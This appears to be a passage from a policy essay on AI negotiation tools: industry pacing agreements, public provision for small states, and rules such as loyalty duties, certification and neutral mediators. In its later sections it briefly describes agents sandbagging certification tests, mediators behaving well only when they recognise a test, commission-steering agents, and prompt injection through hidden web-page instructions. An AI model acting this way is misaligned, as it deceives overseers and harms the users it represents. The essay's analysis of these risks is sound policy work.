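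On 12 September Amodei went further and called for a slowdown in three steps. First, companies would admit outside evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if the others did not. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei the same day.

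Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the United States. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their argument that customers get less for their money when rivals agree to progress more slowly than competition would require. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and that they trace the alleged coordination to the July letter. Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety conversations, but Altman thought the companies could begin without one.

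On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord with President Trump at the White House. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that it provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", and the companies would largely police themselves.

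The laboratories' leaders spoke up again on 30 November. Amodei (2026) outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* covering risk assessment, audits, embedded evaluators and the speed of development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that Hassabis supported a British call for a global pact. By 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws.

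Other countries had little part in this. In September, the presidents of the United States and China agreed on a line for reporting AI emergencies. García Herrero (2026), in *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem*, complains that the rest of the world, including Europe, was not part of the conversation. In November, the two presidents met again in Shenzhen, this time with Russia's president, and agreed on nothing significant, according to The Straits Times' *The trouble with the middle powers project* (2026). The American public took part mainly through its elected representatives and the lawsuit.

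No public evidence shows that AI advice shaped any of these talks. Someone at a laboratory may well have used a model to help write an essay, but nobody has reported a party using AI to estimate another's limits, or rejecting a proposal because it lacked the tools to check it. Smaller states were absent because nobody invited them. Better software would not have changed that directly, but it might help them form a bloc that is harder to ignore. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some control over their technology.

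### Responsible coordination or self-interest?

On one reading, the laboratories acted as responsible competitors should. A company that slows down alone loses ground to less careful rivals, so companies keep racing even when all of them would prefer to slow down. Nolan reports that experts think the laboratories want neutral, government-backed checks that hold everyone to the same rules. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws, who have nothing to sell, also urged the laboratories to work together. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) eight days before Amodei's first essay, they said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic also took a step without waiting for its rivals, delaying the start of training for its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen.

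On the other reading, the leading companies were trying to protect their lead. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that its proposals would require rivals to adopt practices it already had. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb fixed costs that small companies cannot. An audit regime that costs $20 million a year would take 0.05% of revenue at a laboratory with $40 billion in revenue, but would put a start-up with $10 million out of business. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anybody can download and alter.

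The proposals are consistent with both readings. Fixed auditing costs favour large companies. But Amodei also wants laboratories to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, which would probably hold back the leading laboratories most, because they have the most to gain from using their models this way.

People outside the laboratories are in much the same position as the small state with its treaty. A pacing agreement might allow time to make AI safe, or it might be a cartel using safety as an excuse, and a subscriber cannot tell which. The plaintiffs object to private agreements but accept government regulation, so in effect they are demanding an independent check. Chinese officials would have similar doubts. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the United States' lead in AI, and the second essay supports keeping export controls on China while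 seeking its cooperation. Chinese officials could see this as an offer that would keep their country permanently in second place.

### Would building the tools sooner help?

Forethought accepts that coordination tools could help AI companies collude, but still favours developing some of them early. It thinks the tools are so useful that somebody will almost certainly build them anyway, with less thought for the dangers and for who gets access, and that people who start early can influence which versions exist and how soon they spread. It also thinks AI developers will find it hard to choose caution without better ways to coordinate, which fits what the July signatories wrote about competitive pressure. Forethought says it is an open question whether the benefits outweigh the harms overall.

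Faster development need not lengthen the head start of those best placed to adopt new tools, though that is the obvious objection to it. By Forethought's account, businesses would adopt before governments. Suppose a good treaty-analysis tool would normally arrive in January 2029, and companies take six months to adopt it while governments take thirty. Companies would then have it to themselves from July 2029 to July 2031. If extra funding brings the tool forward by two years, with the same adoption times, that period runs from July 2027 to July 2029, which is still two years.

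The tool's earlier arrival is better for a treaty negotiated in 2030, because both sides have it by then, but worse for one negotiated in 2028, because companies have a tool that nobody would otherwise have. Laboratory leaders are already asking for laws and international agreements, so some of the most important talks could easily happen early, which strengthens the objection.

If somebody will build the tools anyway, that is therefore a better reason to influence them than to hurry them. Work that cuts governments' delay from 30 months to 12 would shorten the period when only companies have the tool from 24 months to six, whenever the tool arrived. Forethought recommends some work of this kind, including public tests of how well the tools perform and projects aimed at diplomacy and very large groups. Putting a confidential AI negotiator on general sale sooner would do much less for a ministry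 that takes two years to approve new software.

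## Would public or open provision level the field?

A ministry that takes two years to approve new software could start using an AI negotiation tool sooner if someone else had already chosen, tested and paid for it. Governments, charities and AI companies could provide such tools in several ways, which differ in who pays and how much work the user still has to do.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the user receives | Gap it narrows most | How it could fail |
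|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release of models and scaffolds | The developer pays for training, and users pay to run the software | Software to run and adapt | Availability and quality, for users with technical staff | Users lack the skills to run it |
| Publicly run service | Taxpayers or donors | A working tool with support | Availability | The tool goes out of date, or its owner steers it |
| Credits or subsidies | Taxpayers or donors | Money to spend on private tools | Availability, and quantity up to the credit's limit | Sellers keep the best versions for richer customers |
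| Free publication | The publisher or its donors | Answers to questions the publisher chose | Quality, on public questions | It leaves private questions unanswered |
| Shared expert body | Member states, mainly rich ones | Specialists who use the tools for them | Quality, including skill in using the tools | It is slow to set up and can take few cases |

### What each would give the small state

With an open release, the small state in the ore talks could run a model and a scaffold on rented hardware. No foreign government could switch them off, and nobody outside the ministry would see its questions. The model would be only months behind the best closed ones. But the ministry would need staff to install the software, keep it running and notice when it went wrong. Sharp and colleagues stress that neither open nor proprietary release guarantees a fair outcome by itself.

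A public service would take over that work, but its operator could see the ministry's questions. A thousand questions about one metal contract would reveal a lot about what the ministry wants and fears. The small state could accept that exposure if its own government ran the service, but hardly if the large state did.

Credits would let the ministry buy commercial tools and switch when a better one appeared, but the sellers would still decide what the credits could buy. Sharp and colleagues expect companies to charge premium prices for agents that plan better and connect to more software, and to price large groups of agents beyond what small organisations can afford. They also see a risk that companies will sell weakened "export versions" of their agents abroad, as chip makers have done with processors.

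Subsidies can also feed the arms race described earlier, in which the two sides' tools cancel out. If taxpayers buy the weaker side a tool that only shifts money back from its opponent, everyone's combined gain falls by the price of the tool. A more equal result may be worth that price, but the public gets more for its money from tools that find better deals or catch mistakes.

Published forecasts reach everyone at once, so the large state couldn't use one to lock in a cheap contract before the small state heard that prices would rise. Forethought suggests starting with a newsletter that summarises analysis of public information, or a browser extension that does the same for any claim a reader highlights. It expects the public to benefit mainly through organisations such as news outlets, because using these tools well may take a lot of time and inference compute.

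Publishing some forecasts would hurt the weaker side. A large state negotiating with a small one, for example, would benefit from knowing how many weeks the small state's treasury could last without a deal. And if everyone relies on the same forecast, they will all make the same mistake if it is wrong, which is a good reason to publish the forecaster's past errors too.

A shared expert body would lend small states people who know how to use the tools and when to distrust them. The experiment with Kenyan business owners suggested that this judgement may be what weak users lack most.

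### A guaranteed minimum

Sharp and colleagues discuss "universal basic agency", named by analogy with universal basic income. Every citizen would have a right to some level of help from an autonomous AI agent, which could fill in forms, pursue benefits its user was entitled to, and negotiate. They present this as a subject for research and leave the main choices open, including whether a government should run the agent or subsidise private ones, and how good it would have to be to make a real difference. They also point out that public services might come to be designed around agents, which could leave anyone without one worse off than before agents existed.

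In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines personal agents making millions of small bargains over matters such as a delivery truck's fumes or a neighbour's noise, and accepts that people who can't afford an agent could lose out. Governments or philanthropists could therefore provide baseline agents, much as public defenders represent people who can't pay a lawyer.

One version would work like Sweden's school vouchers, with generous credits for democratic decisions, healthcare and education but none for disputes over garage parking. Another would give everyone the same allowance of computing power to use as they liked, so officials wouldn't have to decide whose needs are essential. Krier thinks a mixture might work best.

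Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind, which could gain from such vouchers, but wrote in a personal capacity. Krier predicts that the cost of baseline agents will approach zero, and notes that a billionaire's phone is no more powerful than anyone else's. The comparison is weaker for negotiation, because a billionaire has no use for a thousand extra phones but might find a better package of terms with a thousand extra agents.

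A free AI agent also doesn't remove the pressure to accept a bad offer. In Krier's own example, a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute for very little because the farmer needs cash now, and an excellent agent would not change that. Pooling agents might help more. If the agents of 10,000 residents can quickly agree on a single price for accepting a factory's emissions, the factory can't make a separate cheap deal with whoever is most desperate.

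### When is a minimum enough?

Baseline provision does not ensure that users have tools as good as their opponents'. No public programme can guarantee this, because opponents may keep their best tools secret. A government could instead try to limit the strongest AI agents, but Sharp and colleagues warn that this might hold back innovation for everyone.

In the supply-chain simulations described earlier, switching from the weakest tier of models to the middle tier prevented nearly all loss-making contracts. The middle tier was much less help in winning a share of the surplus. On the simulations' figures, a small state in the ore talks, facing a buyer with a strong model, would get about $4 million less with a weaker model than with one as strong as the buyer's.

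A minimum is therefore most useful when the main danger is signing something harmful, or when a party has good alternatives and only needs to find them. Examples include a small firm checking a supplier's standard contract and a delegation looking for a damaging clause in a treaty that needs everyone's consent.

Having equally good AI tools matters more when two parties divide a large gain and neither can easily go elsewhere. It matters most in a contest with a single winner, such as a tender for a twenty-year mining concession, where the second-best proposal earns nothing. It would do little for a supplier that the buyer can easily replace.

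### Existing public programmes

Several public programmes already provide AI models, computing power or funding. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model, along with details of how they trained it. A ministry that distrusts both American and Chinese companies might value a Swiss model. But Apertus is a general language model, so someone would have to build a forecaster or a negotiating agent around it.

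The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 to give American researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and models. They could use it to study AI negotiation, but it was not meant for another country's trade ministry or for a tenant in a dispute with a landlord. Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, started in February 2025 with an initial $400 million commitment for AI in the public interest.

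None of these programmes set out to provide forecasts or bargaining agents. The nearest public equivalents are the GIZ and AGNES assistants for small delegations at environmental talks.

A practical test for any such programme is whether a delegation without programmers could get a confidential question answered on the last night of the talks. A research grant would arrive too late, and Apertus could keep the question private only if the delegation had already set up the model.

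### Cheap lawyers for trade disputes

A shared expert body has a much older precedent in trade law. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can bring a case against another member that breaks trade rules, but poor countries often can't afford the lawyers. In 2001 a group of governments founded the Advisory Centre on WTO Law (ACWL) to provide cheap legal help.

Rich countries supply most of the centre's money. *Budget and financing of the Advisory Centre*, a paper from the United Nations' trade law commission (UNCITRAL), sets out the terms. The founding agreement asked each rich member for at least $1 million for an endowment, or $1.25 million towards the first five years' budgets, or both. Developing members pay at least $50,000, $100,000 or $300,000 into the endowment, depending on their income and share of world trade. The least developed countries can use the centre without contributing.

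Clients also pay hourly fees, which the ACWL's *Fees* page lists as 40 Swiss francs for the least developed countries and between 162 and 324 for other clients. The centre charges a government that brings a case and takes it through an appeal for at most 854 hours, which comes to 34,160 francs at the lowest rate and 276,696 at the highest.

The centre gave 201 legal opinions in 2025, and 36 countries asked for its advice, according to the ACWL (2026). It has helped in 74 disputes, about a fifth of all those brought since it opened.

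Bown and McCulloch (2009), in *Developing Countries, Dispute Settlement, and the Advisory Centre on WTO Law*, found that the centre brought almost no new countries into WTO disputes between 2001 and 2008. Of the 17 countries that used it in disputes, only Chad had never taken part in a WTO case before, and Chad merely joined a case that Brazil had started. Developing countries brought about 11 cases a year, down from 13 before the centre existed. But over the same period, the number brought by the United States and the European Community fell from 20 a year to fewer than six, so the centre may have helped poorer countries avoid a similar fall.

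Countries that already knew the system did more with it. Thirteen countries used the centre to bring a case alone, and eight of them had never done that before. Seven countries obtained their first ruling in a case they had brought alone.

Cheaper lawyers also seem to have made smaller cases worth bringing. Bown and McCulloch compared 11 complaints about antidumping duties, the extra tariffs that countries put on imports they consider unfairly cheap. The complaining country's exports had been worth a median of $2.6 million a year in the five cases with the centre's help, and about $25 million in the other six. The smallest case concerned batteries from Bangladesh, which had been selling India only $315,430 worth a year. A full case could cost roughly as much as a year of those exports at the centre's highest current rate, but would cost a small fraction of that at its lowest.

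Bown and McCulloch call the results suggestive because there were only eleven cases and each country chose whether to ask for help. They also measured how countries used the legal system, not how much they gained from it. The study therefore supports a modest hope that a shared body providing AI assistance may help weak parties pursue claims they already know about, though it may do little for those who have never taken part.

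Even with cheaper lawyers, a government still had to notice that another country had broken the rules before it could complain. Developing countries mostly challenged visible measures such as antidumping duties. The United States and the European Community brought most of the cases about less visible measures, such as subsidies to a competitor.

The centre could not approach exporters to look for such cases, because it could work only with their governments. Bown and McCulloch warn that cheap public lawyers might even reduce the information available about violations, since private law firms have less reason to look for them if the client will then take the case to the centre. AI could be especially useful for finding violations, because a tool that compared other countries' budgets, tax rules and customs decisions with their treaty promises might find a case that a small ministry didn't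 know it had.

### What a shared forecasting service would cost

The forecasts would be the cheap part of public provision. FutureSearch's answer to Scott Alexander in July 2026 cost $8. At that price, 1,000 questions a year from each of 100 small delegations would cost $800,000 a year in total. At the company's August list price of 15 cents to $2 a question, they would cost $15,000 to $200,000.

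Staff would cost much more than the forecasts. UNCITRAL's sample budget for a proposed centre to help states in disputes with foreign investors is $4.87 million a year before rent. That would cover 21 staff and capacity for eight to ten cases a year. The members' yearly meeting alone, with interpreters and translated documents, would cost about $405,000, half as much as the forecasts for all 100 delegations.

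A forecasting body with the same running costs would cost $5.67 million a year, or $56,700 for each delegation. If the price of forecasts fell to a thirteenth of its current level within a year, the total would fall by only 13 per cent. Private data and training would be extra. For example, a $20,000 subscription to shipping data for each delegation would add $2 million, and a two-day course for two officials from each delegation would take 400 working days.

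Delegates may also run out of time to read the answers before the centre runs out of money. Reading 1,000 answers at ten minutes each takes 167 hours, about a month's work for one person in a delegation of two. The centre's analysts could help delegates choose fewer, better questions and summarise the answers. If all hundred delegations had half their questions in common, the analysts could also ask those 500 questions once and publish the answers, which would cost $4,000 instead of $400,000.

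Even a few million dollars a year can be hard to secure. The WTO reported that a serious cash shortage in 2025 affected most of its operations, including technical assistance to poorer members. An endowment like the ACWL's gives some protection, since a donor that loses interest can't take back what it has already paid.

A new international body might also arrive too late. Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says it has supported the investment centre since 2017. Governments approved the centre's statute in principle in July 2024, and the final text was on the commission's agenda in June 2026, according to UNCITRAL (2026). Nine years is a very long time in AI, and adding forecasters to an organisation that already has members, premises and a budget would be much quicker.

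### Steering, lock-in and old software

Governments that pay for a public tool may want to influence its answers. A state service might play down a forecast that embarrassed ministers, and a donor might prefer an assistant that does not point out loopholes the donor uses. A few rich countries could easily provide most of a shared body's budget. UNCITRAL's *Financing of the Advisory Centre and the entry into force* describes a hypothetical centre with 20 members that pay in proportion to their UN dues. Four of them would provide almost 83 per cent of the money. Limiting each member to 10 per cent of the budget would cut their combined share to 40 per cent, but poorer members would have to make up the difference.

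Another protection is to give donors less say than their share of the funding would suggest. A board of six manages the ACWL independently of the assembly of member governments, according to the ACWL's *Organisational Structure* page. Rich members provide most of the money but nominate only two of the six. Bown and McCulloch also see an advantage in the centre's position outside the WTO, which helps keep it out of the politics of trade negotiations.

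Clients may also be one another's opponents. Nine of the first 19 complaints that the ACWL supported were against other developing countries. When Honduras brought a case over the Dominican Republic's treatment of cigarettes, the centre's lawyers represented Honduras, and the Dominican Republic used an outside lawyer from the centre's list. A forecasting service would similarly need separate analysts and records for each side. Otherwise one delegation's questions could reveal its plans to the other.

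A government that gives everyone the same company's tool risks the lock-in that Sharp and colleagues warn about. It also risks losing the service overnight, as Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 in June 2026. A public service could reduce both risks by renting models from two companies and keeping an open-weight model in reserve. This would cost more and probably give slightly worse results than always using the best single model, but the service could change suppliers during a negotiation.

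Public software also tends to stay in use long after better versions exist, which is a serious problem when AI improves so quickly. If the best closed models keep improving at the rate Mozilla estimates, then by the end of a three-year contract without upgrades, a ministry's model could complete tasks only about one-ninetieth as long as the best model could. A guarantee should therefore limit the service's lag behind the best tools on general sale, to six months for example, because any fixed test score would soon be out of date. The service could meet this standard by renting models and retesting them every few months, rather than training its own.

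### Who else would use the tools?

A large state can use any tool available to a small one, and can add its own data and more inference compute. The small state may still catch up considerably. Suppose a draft treaty has 20 loopholes. Without AI, the large state's lawyers find 14, and the small state's two delegates find four of those. With a free tool, both sides find the same 16, and the large state pays for extra searches that find two more. The number known only to the large state falls from ten to two, though those two could still be enough to ruin the treaty for the small state.

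Secret information limits what open tools can do. Forethought's best guess is that automated analysis of public information would still do more good than harm, because so much of that information goes unused. It is not confident about this and wants people to test it.

Free tools would also help people with bad intentions. Forethought worries that better foresight could help people make plans that benefit themselves at everyone else's expense. The danger depends on what is free. A published forecast, such as one of the wheat harvest, gives a criminal little help. The operator of a public service can refuse requests and close accounts, but the maker of an open-weight model can't cut off a criminal who has downloaded it.

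A cautious government could therefore publish forecasts and scaffolds and offer the strongest models only through a service it can monitor. Users would then depend on whoever ran the service. A small state negotiating with that government might be better off with an open-weight model, even one a few months behind.

### Advice without the means to act

Even excellent advice may be of little use to someone who can't afford to follow it. London Business School's *Collaborative AI approach is essential for the greater good* describes a "foresight gap" in East African farming. AI tools are getting better at predicting rainfall and crop failure, and multinational companies use such predictions to change where they buy, but small farmers often lack the irrigation or credit to act on them. If a forecast leads a buyer to switch suppliers, the farmer could lose a customer as well as a crop. The article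 gives examples and no measurements, but it identifies a real weakness in plans that provide only information. It calls for public forecasting tools that cooperatives and local governments can use, and for large companies to help their suppliers prepare.

The small state in the ore talks might also gain more from a loan than from a better AI model. In the earlier example using Rubinstein's bargaining model, a loan that made the small state as patient as the large one would gain it about $5.3 million, compared with about $4 million from matching the large state's AI model. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from very different methods, but a donor that wants fairer deals should consider offering credit as well as software.

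Legal advice has the same weakness. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since its last member's term ended in 2020, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). A government that loses a case can appeal anyway, which leaves the case unresolved. Members still launched 13 disputes in 2025, so they evidently see some value in the system.

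Bohanes and Garza, one of whom was a lawyer at the ACWL, considered obstacles such as poor countries' limited power to retaliate and the length of WTO cases. They concluded that the greatest constraints were inside the developing countries themselves and that their governments had to act first. Even if an outside body tells a trade ministry that it has a strong case, the ministry still has to decide whether to bring it.

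Users of AI agents may also be unable to use them where the bargaining happens. Pattison and colleagues describe how online platforms block or slow down agents, often without telling anyone. Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms of service. In Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, a preliminary injunction pointed towards a legal test under which an agent would need the platform's permission as well as its user's. A marketplace could still block shopping agents even if a government gave every citizen an excellent one.

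## Could rules for AI-assisted bargaining protect the weaker side?

Rules can change how a negotiation works even if one side keeps the better tool. One sale in Anthropic's office market is a convenient case for testing such rules. An employee named Celine was selling a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. It sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was Celine's agent and for $38 when Haiku was. Neither person knew which model represented them or approved the deal before it closed, an arrangement Anthropic does not recommend outside an experiment.

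### A duty of loyalty

Under agency law, human agents such as lawyers owe loyalty, care and obedience to the people they represent. Pattison and colleagues think this law is a good model for AI delegates. But software is not a legal person, so the duties would have to fall on the software's provider.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, worry about AI agents that belong to the companies that dominate online search and shopping. They want "agent advocates" that act only for their users and run on the user's own device or a private cloud. These agents could carry a credential certifying a fiduciary duty, an obligation to put the user's interests first. They concede that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably loyal.

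A discussion draft of a US Senate bill, the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), would write a similar duty into law. Providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. An agent could not benefit itself at its user's expense, cause foreseeable harm or go against the user's reasonable expectations. It would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user can see. Users could not waive these protections. The FTC could remove a provider that broke the rules from the register, and would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

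None of this would clearly have helped Celine. Haiku was loyal but bargained worse, and a court would be unlikely to call selling a broken bike for $38 imprudent. The buyer, Rowan, might have had a better complaint, because in the $65 version Rowan's agent opened by telling the whole market it had up to $100 to spend. That revealed little in an office where everyone had $100, but a delegate that did the same in the ore talks would have cost its government millions.

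A loyal agent also has no duty to the other side. Even if both agents are perfectly loyal, the stronger one will press its advantage. A duty of loyalty matters more when an agent has a reason to act against its user's interests, such as a shopping agent whose owner earns $3 when the user buys one bike and $10 when the user buys another.

A provider could get round the duty by having its agent choose, from several acceptable options, the one that pays a higher commission. No single purchase would look disloyal, and only someone who compared thousands of records would see the pattern. The draft also covers only dealings on platforms with more than 50 million American customers, so it leaves out a market of 69 colleagues and most suppliers' negotiations.

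Independent certifiers could check agents, and under the draft their approval would count as evidence of compliance. The draft bars a certifier from getting most of its revenue from a single provider or platform, but one with three equal clients would qualify even if all its revenue came from the companies it certified. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites TRUSTe as a warning, because it certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with TRUSTe's seal were less trustworthy than sites without it.

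### Saying which model is at the table

Under a disclosure rule, Celine could have learned that the agent was Haiku, but that name means nothing to most people. A more useful label would give a test result, for example that sellers using this model got about 13 per cent less than sellers using the company's best one. The office experiment implies roughly that gap for an item of average price. With that information, Celine could have decided whether to pay for an upgrade.

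A label that only the agent's own user can read is safer than one that everybody can read. If Rowan's agent had known it faced a weak opponent, it could have pushed harder, and Chan and colleagues warn that identifying information can help attackers choose their targets.

American law may already cover some failures to disclose. The FTC can act against an omission that misleads reasonable consumers and affects their choices. Pattison and colleagues apply this standard to websites that secretly block or slow down their customers' agents. It might also apply to a provider that advertised its best model and quietly switched to a cheaper one at busy times. The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, but that requirement doesn't cover how well the system bargains.

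Labels also require effort from the people they are meant to protect. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) describes how companies made cookie consent difficult to navigate, and how the resulting frustration became an argument against privacy law. If an AI agent makes forty purchases a month, its user could receive forty notices and read none of them.

A wealthy party can comply with a rule that requires it to disclose its AI model and still keep its full advantage. A retailer could truthfully say that it uses the same model as its supplier without revealing that it rehearsed the negotiation ten thousand times to find the best instructions.

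### Refusing a stronger opponent

Some users might prefer not to face a stronger agent. Chan and colleagues suggest certificates that state an agent's capabilities, so that users could tell their agents to deal only with others no stronger than themselves. Their main concern is that strong agents may find it easier to take control of weak ones through prompt injection. Kapoor and colleagues imagine passing agents' transactions through independent clearinghouses, where users could insist on opponents of equal capability. They hope this would also discourage an arms race.

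A clearinghouse could privately compare two agents' certificates and connect the agents only if they match, so a weak agent would not have to reveal its weakness to a stronger one. Some evidence suggests that mismatches cost the weaker side money. When the seller in Anthropic's market had Opus, buyers with Haiku paid an average of $24.18 and buyers with Opus paid $18.63, although they were not all buying the same things.

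But refusing to deal with other models makes a sale less likely. Suppose Celine would accept as little as $20 for the bike. If Haiku deals with anyone, it has an 80 per cent chance of selling at $38, for an average gain of $14.40. If it deals only with other Haikus, it might get $45 but have only a 50 per cent chance of a sale, for an average gain of $12.50. Matching would then leave Celine worse off. A clearinghouse that lent the weaker party a better model for the negotiation would avoid this problem, but somebody would have to pay for it.

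The certificates would be hard to get right. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent's behaviour cannot establish its identity, because the agent may respond differently to the same request each time. Cryptographic credentials can tie an agent to its owner and so show who is responsible for it, but they don't show how well it negotiates. General ability is also a poor guide to negotiating skill, as Qwen3-Max's results in the supply-chain simulations showed.

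A company could also have its agent bargain badly during the test, or improve the agent after certification. Chan and colleagues say that detecting such changes would probably require examining the agent's activity logs, and that nobody yet has a good way to do that without invading users' privacy. Large buyers can avoid the rules even more easily by requiring suppliers to deal with their agent. A supplier whose software rejects that agent will lose the customer.

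### Checks before a deal and second thoughts after it

A user can set up an automatic check without anyone else's cooperation. Chan and colleagues call this kind of safeguard an oversight layer, meaning software that monitors an agent and lets a person or another program stop an action. In a contract negotiation, the user sets limits before the talks begin. The agent sends any proposed deal to a separate program, which recalculates the costs and payments, then approves the deal, blocks it or passes it to a person.

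Such a program could have caught the loss-making contracts that the weakest models accepted in about a fifth of the supply-chain negotiations. It would have stopped the $38 sale only if Celine had set a higher minimum. Someone who doesn't know what a broken bike is worth may set the minimum too low to help, or so high that the bike never sells.

Users can enforce this rule themselves, but an opponent can still impose a loss through contract terms that the program doesn't check. If 70 units cost $2,100 to make, an offer of $2,150 passes the check because it leaves a $50 profit. If the buyer then pays 90 days late and the seller borrows at 12 per cent a year, interest of about $64 turns that profit into a loss. An opponent could also find the lowest price the seller would accept by raising its offer a dollar at a time until the program stopped blocking it. The agent should therefore aim well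 above the minimum and never explain a refusal.

Cooling-off periods let people back out after a deal is made. EU consumers can cancel many online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, says it wants businesses to respect this right for in-app purchases too. The right protects people who buy from businesses, so it would not have covered Celine, who was a private seller.

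Even a broader right would have helped only if Celine had a reason to doubt the price. A seller could check the price by rerunning the negotiation with a different model during the cooling-off period. If the second run ended at $65, the seller could cancel and ask for more, at the risk of losing the buyer.

In the sale of a bike, the other side would hardly mind a right to cancel within 14 days. In the ore talks, that right would be worth a lot to the small state, which could back out if the metal's price rose and keep the deal if it fell. The large state would demand a lower price in return. If both sides could cancel, the one with the better forecasting tool would benefit more.

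Chan and colleagues also discuss rollbacks, which undo an agent's actions. A rollback might be allowed, for example, if an auditor certified that someone had taken control of the agent through prompt injection. This remedy is narrower than a cooling-off period, so the other side would have less reason to fear that a deal would be undone, but it would not help someone whose agent had negotiated badly.

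### A mediator that both sides can inspect

If Celine would have accepted $30 for the bike and Rowan would have paid $80, a neutral mediator that knew both figures could have changed the price by proposing the midpoint, $55, whichever models the two had. But Rowan's agent could still have lowered the proposal to $40 by claiming that Rowan would pay at most $50.

To make sure the mediator is neutral, the parties could start by agreeing on the model, its instructions and the formula for dividing the gains, with each side keeping a copy. Reading the code would show whether the operator had written in an obvious bias, but it would reveal much less about the model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers learned in training that nobody can interpret just by reading them.

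So the parties should also test the mediator. They could do this cheaply by giving it invented cases, each one twice, with the names of the buyer and seller swapped. If the mediator tilted the price of a $95 million ore contract by $2 million towards the large state, it would propose an average of $93 million when that state was the buyer and $97 million when that state was the seller. If individual proposals varied with a standard deviation of $5 million, 25 pairs of cases would reveal the bias about four times out of five.

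The parties then need proof that the operator is running the version they tested. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a working prototype that identifies a program by its code. It produces cryptographic evidence showing who is operating the program and that nobody has substituted different code. Afterwards, auditors could check a sample of cases. In Forethought's related sketch of AI arbitration, a party that disputes a ruling can pay a small fee for a deeper automated review, or a larger one to involve people.

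A mediator might behave well only on cases it recognises as tests, so the invented cases would have to look real. Swapping names also fails to detect a bias towards whoever argues better, because Opus would probably write a more persuasive submission than Haiku under either name. A mediator that accepted only figures and ranked priorities would be harder to sway with persuasive writing, though it might miss some of the unusual trades that make mediation worthwhile.

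The parties would enforce the result by contract. Forethought says that AI rulings need either recognition by the courts or an agreement that is carried out automatically, for example by releasing money held in escrow. It is unsure how hard the legal side would be, and thinks today's systems can't be as neutral as the full version requires.

A stronger party expects to do better by haggling, so its easiest option is to refuse a mediator. It might also accept one but choose the operator. A retailer with 2,000 negotiations a year is a far more valuable client than a supplier with one, so an operator that depends on the retailer's business has a reason to favour it. Competing sellers who shared a mediator could raise a different problem, because the mediator would hold all their confidential figures, as RealPage's software did for landlords.

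### What the law already covers

Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet". No laws have been written specifically for this purpose, but older laws cover some of the same issues.

In the United States, the FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it substantially harms consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the harm, and the benefits don't outweigh it. Using a better model to drive a hard bargain would rarely meet that test. Pattison and colleagues add that the FTC's power to make broad new rules is fragile, because appeals courts have recently struck down several. Antitrust law offers agents little help either, since a company generally has no duty to assist its competitors. A marketplace would have a weaker defense if it redesigned its site purely to shut out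 rival agents.

The AI AGENT Act would give people a right to use a registered agent on a large platform, and the platform would have to admit it on fair terms. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill does not settle when an agent's promise legally binds its user. The bill also does not specify who pays for an agent's mistakes, such as booking a far more expensive hotel than the user had in mind. Senator Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

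The EU has broader consumer rules. Its Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading and aggressive conduct by businesses towards consumers before, during and after a sale. It also applies to foreign businesses that target people in the EU. On 11 November 2026, the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) proposed to replace the directive with a regulation that would apply directly in every member country.

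The EU's proposed Digital Fairness Act would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers or otherwise distort their economic behaviour, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover. It is less clear whether the ban would apply if a seller hid an instruction on a web page that only a shopping agent would read. The seller could argue that it had manipulated a machine, since the shopper never saw the instruction. The wording on distorting economic behaviour may be broad enough to defeat that argument.

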